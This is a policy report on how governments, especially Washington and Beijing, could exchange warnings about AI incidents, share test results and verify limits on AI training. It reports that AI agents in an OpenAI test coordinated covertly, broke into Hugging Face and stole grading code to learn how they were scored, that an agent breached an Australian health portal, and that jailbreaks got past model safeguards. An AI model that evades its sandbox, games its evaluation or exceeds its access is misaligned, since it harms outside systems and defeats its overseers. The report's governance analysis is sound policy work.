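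In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for cases that got stuck. The arrangement lapsed within a few years as relations worsened. An AI channel could make refusals to respond rarer by having duty officers exchange test messages every day, so that acknowledging a message becomes routine and has no political meaning, though ministers could still refuse to take a call.

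### Nuclear accidents

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, Moscow did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention applies to an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then keep them updated on details such as the weather, the likely spread and the protective measures it has taken, and answer affected countries'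 requests for more information promptly, as far as is reasonable. Every member must name a contact point for these notices, and the agency must be reachable at all hours.

The requirement to give notice "forthwith" sets no specific deadline, and the country where the accident happens decides whether its release could matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country gave notice of an accident.

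Other countries could at least detect the ruthenium for themselves, as Sweden had detected the fallout from Chernobyl. An AI incident releases nothing into the air for them to detect. If an agent gets out of a test without attacking anyone, only the developer's records may show it. The victim of an attack may notice it, but usually can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign state or a company's experiment.

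### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give officials more help in deciding when to warn. The 2005 version contains a test with four questions:

1. Is the event's impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

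If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to send the notice. The regulations also let a country consult the WHO in confidence when it lacks the information to complete the test.

The WHO may follow up press reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to come forward. It can ask the country concerned whether the reports are true, and the country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, WHO staff noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authorities about unexplained pneumonia. They asked Beijing about it on 1 January and received information on 3 January. The reply was late, but the WHO had not needed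 the government's permission to start the process. The channel between Washington and Beijing has no third party that could make such a request.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The health test needs only small changes to suit AI. Officials could ask whether the actual or potential harm is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could affect people in other countries, and whether another government might respond dangerously, for example by mistaking the event for an attack. As in the health test, answering yes to two of these questions would require a warning.

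In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its account in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

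The answer to the question about unusual events is clearly yes, since hundreds of agents had organised an attack that no human ordered. The answer to the question about other countries is probably also yes, because people all over the world download models from Hugging Face, and an intruder who tampered with one could cause trouble in many places at once. Those two answers would be enough to require a warning even if officials knew little else.

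The other two are harder. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but nobody could have been sure of that in the first hours, because its seriousness depended on what the agents had taken or changed and whether they had stopped. A dangerous response from abroad was possible but unlikely, since the target was a company and not a government network. It would have been much more likely if the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry.

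Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see an attack on its systems and was trying to stop it, while OpenAI had the records that connected the attack to its test. OpenAI has also said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. An official who heard only from Hugging Face would have had reason to suspect an ordinary hacker, and one who heard only from OpenAI might have thought a test had gone wrong inside the company. METR's account combined much more of the evidence, but it appeared weeks later.

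An alert could stall first between the company and its own government. The clock in the health regulations starts when national officials hear of an event, and no general federal law requires an American developer to tell them about one like this. The alert could stall again when officials apply Bessent's threshold. A break-in at a technology company headquartered in New York may look like a police matter, and an administration that wants to lead in AI has little reason to publicize that American AI agents escaped. Even a prompt alert would have gone to Beijing, and France, where Hugging Face also has a large office, would have needed a separate line.

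Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked the work. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the team turned to an open model from China. Delangue was arguing for open models, which his company hosts, but a government that receives a warning may run into the same refusals. Developers could arrange in advance for trusted defenders to get past them.

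### How the Medicare warning reached Canberra

OpenAI emailed the Australian government's public tip-off address 83 days after its agent breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI staff had documented the breach by 12 August, 29 days before the email. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have shortened the first 83 days only if OpenAI had told Washington first. It might have saved most of the last nine days, when the message was being passed up from a mailbox meant for the public.

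A developer could shorten the long wait before the email by having its incident plan require staff to identify the owner of any outside system that an agent has entered, and to warn that owner while staff are still investigating. To prevent another delay like the nine days after the email, governments could copy the nuclear convention and publish a contact point, with someone always on duty who can recognise an urgent report about AI.

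ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI called for governments and critical infrastructure operators everywhere to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities. Such channels would help, but the Medicare warning went to the wrong mailbox and was already very late when it arrived.

### Legal deadlines in Europe and the United States

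The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty to report incidents involving frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the reporting deadlines in days. The American rules are mostly state laws.

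| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
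| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines are for a first report, which may be incomplete. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. This is sensible for AI because a company may know within hours that something is wrong but need weeks to find out why.

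The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, or when it discovers or identifies the incident, so a company that is slow to notice doesn't miss them. If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell the EU by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the EU would have had no duty to tell Australia.

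The European duty may also not fully cover agents that a company uses only internally, since the Act regulates models that developers place on the EU market. Under California's law, it is a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the actions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description.

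Victims often have shorter deadlines than developers. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, important organisations such as hospitals and energy companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must mention any possible effects in other countries, and national authorities then inform other affected EU members where appropriate. This is the closest existing arrangement to a complete warning chain from an organisation to a foreign government, but it stays within the EU and starts with the victim, who may not know that an AI system was responsible.

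### Exposed weaknesses and blame

A useful warning can give away secrets. If American officials tell Beijing that an AI agent got through a widely used defence, they reveal how capable the agent was and where other systems are weak, including American ones. Beijing would have the same worry about reporting incidents with its own models.

Missile notices avoid this problem because the date and place of a launch are enough to prevent a misunderstanding, without a description of the missile. An AI alert can start similarly, with the time, the kind of system affected, whether the agent is still active and a statement that nobody ordered the attack. This might be enough to stop the receiver from retaliating, but protecting the receiver's computers could require details of the flaw. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies could share those later, preferably once a repair is available. Kyle Chan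 of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

The fear of blame is well founded. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa promptly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days, many countries banned flights from the region, and South Africa complained that the bans punished it for good science. A government that reports an AI incident might likewise see others block its companies' products. China has a particular reason to worry, because the United States could cite an accident at a Chinese laboratory to justify tighter controls on chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc, but Washington could still use what it learns later.

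Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny countries technology, as Roytburg reports. A promise not to use warnings as grounds for trade restrictions would address part of that concern. It would be hard to enforce, since a government can usually give another reason for the restrictions.

Companies fear the courts as well. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may lead lawyers to advise other developers to put as little as possible in writing. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The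 protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could keep a warning sent promptly from being used as evidence against the company that sent it, while leaving the company liable for careless testing. It should not protect a company that hides an incident.

A harder problem is that a warning may be false. A state that had attacked a rival's power grid could use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent, and the rival would have no quick way to check. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a sequence of steps to the Security Council that takes account of this. Governments would first agree on simple prohibitions, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then create a global alert system.

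His order makes sense for a worldwide system that countries would have to trust with their security, but it is too cautious for a line between two governments. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline nine years before they first limited their nuclear arsenals, even though neither could check most of what the other wrote. A lie sent over a line can do harm, but a government without a line would still have to guess what had happened, with nobody to ask.

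## What AI companies disclose, and how governments test models together

Governments would need fewer emergency warnings if they knew what a model could do before something went wrong. Most of what they know about models comes from the developers, which publish safety plans, let government institutes test some models before release, and occasionally tell officials when they discover something dangerous. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, and it favours the US government because most of the leading developers are American.

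### Safety plans after Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, made safety promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company explains which risks it would consider intolerable, how it will test whether a model is approaching them, and what it will do if so. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds.

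METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories were among the eight companies without one. One of the 12, from Elon Musk's xAI, was only a draft. xAI released the final version in August, about three months after its own deadline.

The frameworks were weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored all 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had said in numbers how much risk it would accept, or at what level of capability it would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably without new ideas.

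Companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing a model weeks before its safety report. Google disagreed, and the politicians could not penalize it.

The text of the commitments also treats governments unequally. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but they should still share it with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. The text does not mention the governments of other countries where people use the model.

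### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU backs similar promises with law. Besides reporting incidents, developers covered by its AI Act must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply, and a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to catastrophic risk.

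Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office its safety framework and, when it puts a model on the market, a report on the model's risks. The report must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. In most cases the company must bring in outside evaluators as well. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

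Few other governments outside the United States have as strong a legal claim to information from American developers as the EU does. But the reports are largely confidential, so EU officials learn more from them than anyone else does. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, although the Act covers Chinese models sold in Europe.

The US government chose to rely on promises that are not backed by law. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

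The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by the end of January. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

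It is also unclear how freely the auditors can speak. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what independent evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information. Some cuts are reasonable, since a report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but readers can't tell whether a cut was made for that reason or to protect the company.

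### Testing before release

Government institutes can check some of what companies tell them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, get access to certain models before the public does. In their first joint test of this kind, in November 2024, they tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming skills, and how well its safeguards held. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards), and most of them worked.

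How much the testers find depends on what the company lets them see. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models with some protections switched off, along with the internal rules its safety systems were meant to enforce. This let the testers study what the models could do separately from how well the safeguards worked. They reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that an attacker could have combined with another trick to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

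The institutes share the results with the developer before the public, and may later publish a summary. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they get free advice from people with access to classified knowledge. It also means other governments usually learn only what is in the summary.

In June 2026 the US government began to intervene much more forcefully. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred people who were not US citizens from using it or the closely related Mythos, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for security flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it cut off everybody. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic built a better system for detecting jailbreaks. By then OpenAI had limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. According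 to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, both companies complied but asked for a more predictable process.

In August the US administration finished the voluntary review scheme that the June executive order had called for, which covers cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials briefed the major companies privately and do not plan to publish the details. Senate Democrats asked for a public framework, and a conservative think tank filed a freedom of information request. Foreign ministries have little chance of learning what the reviewers look for, let alone what they find, if even American senators can't read the rules.

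### The network of institutes

Ten governments coordinate their testing through a network that began in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the old name.

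The new name fits the members' joint work, which has mostly been learning how to measure. For their first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare methods. The Singaporean institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (SG AISI, 2024) reports that Singapore's team scored 89.9% on school mathematics problems, well below the American team's 96.4%. The three teams shared their code and records and found that the differences came from how their software extracted answers and how long it let the model reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

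A reading test produced a wider gap, with scores of 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. This time the cause was a difference in method rather than a mistake. The Americans had given the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. Three friendly governments could sort this out in weekly meetings, but two rivals that got different results when testing whether a model would help with biological weapons might suspect each other of bad faith, as happened after the 1958 experts' report on nuclear tests.

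The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every other member except the United States took part. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and jailbreaks were a particular problem. The members also found that they could not leave the marking of responses to another AI model, because human speakers of a language caught errors that it missed.

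A third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. One group of institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and another tested their hacking skills. The main purpose was again to learn how to run such tests.

By February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, report their methods and uncertainties, and check the transcripts. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they had not settled, including how much evaluators should share. Full details let others repeat a test, but might also help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. The network completed its first guide to good practice in Seoul that summer. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions a proposal by the Canadian institute to publish the purpose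 and method of every test while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about weapons.

The network's joint testing is useful groundwork, much like the seismologists' trials, but its first two exercises used models that were already public. The members have no common arrangement for testing unreleased models. Britain gets access to new American models through its own agreements with the companies, but membership in the network does not give Kenya the same access.

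China does not belong to the network, but American testers have studied Chinese models because many are free to download. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a model from the company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Beijing can't examine unreleased American models in the same way, so it may see the arrangement as one-sided.

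Leaving China out also weakens the network. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and by mid-2026 the British institute had found that the leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If the members find a dangerous ability in an American model, they may have less than a year before a Chinese company releases a downloadable model with a similar ability, and they have no regular way to discuss it with the Chinese government.

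### The restricted release of Mythos

Companies sometimes voluntarily tell governments about a danger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Mythos could find software flaws and write the code to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The company said it had also been discussing the model's abilities with American officials.

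Most of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic described only a few. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't help attackers. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had the report in April.

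Outsiders confirmed much of what Anthropic had said. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure about the practical gain in finding them.

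The restricted release gave defenders time, and the repairs protected people everywhere who installed the updates. But Anthropic decided who would get Mythos, and Politico reported that most of the European cyber agencies it asked had not been able to test the model. Those agencies could install the updates, but they couldn't use Mythos to check their own countries' systems.

### Who heard about the cryptography findings

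In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Its researchers had found both with Mythos, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the company could describe the attacks openly because neither affected systems in use.

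Later findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
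|---|---|---|
| Some time before 2 December | The US government | What the companies had found |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), from its American partner | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
| 2 December | The public, and any government that nobody had told privately | That AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
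| 5 December | The same audience | Which companies, and that the findings did not affect the newest US standards |

The news reached Britain through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, the NCSC's chief technology officer referred the questions to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

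The public announcements were confusing. On 30 November Anthropic published a different, theoretical attack on "post-quantum" cryptography, the new methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Two days later the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, so people could reasonably wonder whether it was recommending something broken. On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the government to calm things down.

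The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and neither they nor the government named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, adds that nobody had said whether the weaknesses only weakened the algorithms or broke them completely. The secrecy has a good reason, because attackers who knew even an algorithm's name would know where to look. But without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before it told the UK government.

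The delay matters because the NSA also spies on foreign communications, and a weakness that it knows about and other governments don't could help it read their messages. No public evidence shows that the agency used these findings that way, but foreign officials will consider the possibility, particularly in Beijing. They also have to decide how quickly to replace their own systems, and a central bank without contacts in American intelligence has only a few press statements to guide that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs by the middle of 2027, while Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

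The companies handled this much better than OpenAI handled the Medicare breach. They took the problem to a government with the expertise to judge it, before attackers were known to have found it.

### What rivals tell one another

AI companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, attempts to misuse them, and worrying new abilities. Sharing helps because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Competition law limits what else they may discuss.

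All six companies are American. Their agreement covers sharing among the companies, so officials don't automatically see the information. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to detect Chinese companies that trained models on their output. They have a legitimate interest in stopping this, but using the forum this way makes it hard to imagine a Chinese company joining.

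Rival companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested two Claude models and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, all already public (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025; The Decoder, *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*). Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own models, while the general-purpose GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70% of the time in one test, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies published their results, so governments could read them too.

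In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, add that the plan covered public models. The companies got as far as drawing up contracts before dropping the talks, for reasons that have not been disclosed.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests possible reasons why the companies did not agree. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train its own. A written warning from a rival would also count against a company in court if it released the model anyway and somebody got hurt. The liability argument is more convincing, because anyone can already query a public model and fear of copying did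 not prevent the exchange in 2025. Ehsan concludes that only a rule binding every developer would work, because a company that volunteers creates evidence against itself while its competitors do not.

AI companies may return to the idea of checking each other's models. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But competitors that approve each other's products might be lenient, so governments would still need their own testers.

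### Who decides what officials learn

Critics object that companies choose what officials learn. Companies have less of that control than they did in 2023, because government testers now produce their own evidence and European law requires some disclosures. But testers mostly see models that companies are preparing to release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, so a review before release would not have covered them. To review internal use as well, testers or auditors would need access to the models that companies use internally and to records of what those models do.

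The complaint that foreign governments are the last to be told is largely correct, though companies are only partly to blame. The Seoul commitments encouraged companies to share information privately with their home governments. The US government decided to bar foreigners from Fable 5, and American officials helped decide what to disclose publicly about the cryptography findings. Britain is better informed because it has a strong institute and a close intelligence relationship with the United States. The EU has a law and a large market. A country without such advantages usually has to wait for a public statement.

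Companies could reduce this inequality with little effort. When a developer tells its home government about a danger that crosses borders, it could also send a short notice telling all ten members of the testing network what kind of system is at risk and what to do about it, but not how an attack would work. The US government might object to some of these notices, especially if its spies were using the flaw. The network could also share the notices with countries outside it, including China, which runs much of the same software.

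## Research on how an AI agreement could be checked

Governments can use joint testing to learn what a model does once its developer hands it over, but not to find out whether a rival has trained another model in secret. An agreement that limited how countries build AI would need a way to check for secret training. Some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet, so engineers would have to start work long before the diplomats met.

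### Why diplomats need engineers first

In 2025 an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice-president, about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes his answer to explain why checks on AI matter. A government that can't see what its rival is doing has little reason to hold back its own companies.

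The agreements governments can realistically sign therefore depend partly on engineering. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, sorted possible agreements by how well countries could check them. Countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but the researchers expected that they could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI in weapons were the hardest to check, with "very limited" prospects today and only limited ones after five years. This suggests that the pledge on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be hard to verify, because foreign inspectors would have to look inside a country's command systems.

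Most research concentrates on the chips in large data centres, because data and algorithms are much easier to hide.

### Checking what a country declares and what it hides

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A government has to check that the other side's declarations are true, for example that a model came from the training run its developer described and passed the required safety tests. It also has to check that the other side has left nothing out, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

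Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each layer could expose cheating by itself, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected. They found a plausible solution to every technical difficulty they identified, but much of the equipment has yet to be built or stress-tested. Until then, they expect that a determined state could get round the layers that rely on hardware.

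In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. The table combines his ratings with Baker and colleagues' view of the methods that rely on people.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each new chip | Older or smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Needs engineering but no new science |
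| Inspections | How many chips are on a site | Hidden sites, and work done between visits | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Large users of electricity, and perhaps the kind of work | Small sites and disguised work | Usable now for rough detection |
| Training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Runs that nobody declared | Needs research |
| Metering inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Older chips, and chips that someone has altered | Needs research |
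| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites and secret plans | Unknown, and hard to prove to others | In use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Anything that loyal staff conceal | Could start soon |

A registry is feasible because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every new chip and track it to a data centre, somewhat as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Of roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

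Software could help show where a chip is. Servers at known locations send the chip a coded request and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Inspections need no new technology, and inspectors already visit chemical plants, but counting chips doesn't show what they have computed. Training records could fill part of this gap. During a training run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and gives inspectors a hash of it, the kind of digital fingerprint that Anthropic published for its Mythos reports. Later, the inspectors choose a stretch of the run at random. The developer provides the saved copies from the start and end of that stretch,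 along with the data used in between, and a trusted computer repeats that part of the training. If the result matches the later copy, the developer probably described that stretch honestly. Researchers still have to work out how to detect data that a dishonest developer has designed to pass this test.

Chips that metered their own work would give more direct evidence, but they are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Each country would also suspect the other's chips of containing something extra. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices attached to existing equipment, which engineers could design and install in perhaps as little as several months. The devices can be simple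 enough for both countries to inspect, or even to make together. They are the more promising option, although they require access to every data centre the agreement covers.

Methods that rely on people could start sooner. A large secret project needs many engineers, and any of them might talk. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, which outsiders can't easily judge. Intelligence agencies don't need anyone's permission, but they may be unable to convince other countries of their findings without exposing a source.

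### A cap on training, in numbers

Several proposed agreements would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose one led by the United States and China. The cap could be, for example, 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), which was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI until President Trump revoked the order.

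Inspectors can't see operations, but they can count chips and hours. Assume a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and that in practice the developer gets 40% of that speed:

**10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour**

**10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours**

That is 10,000 chips running for about 290 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. If a country declares a data centre of 10,000 such chips and says it used them for training for only a month of the year, inspectors know that training there stayed under the cap, provided the declaration is true. The calculation also depends on what counts as an operation, because chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers.

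A developer could get round the cap by splitting the run, for example into ten declared runs of 10²⁵ operations, each occupying 10,000 chips for 29 days. No single run would break the rule, but if each continued from the model the previous one produced, the last model would have received the full 10²⁶ operations. The agreement would therefore have to count all the training in a model's history. Ansari describes related loopholes, such as training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or letting a finished model do more computing each time it answers a question.

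Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if nobody cheated. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with an eighth as many. The run would need only 1,250 chips for 290 days and would be well within the limit. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly to keep it effective.

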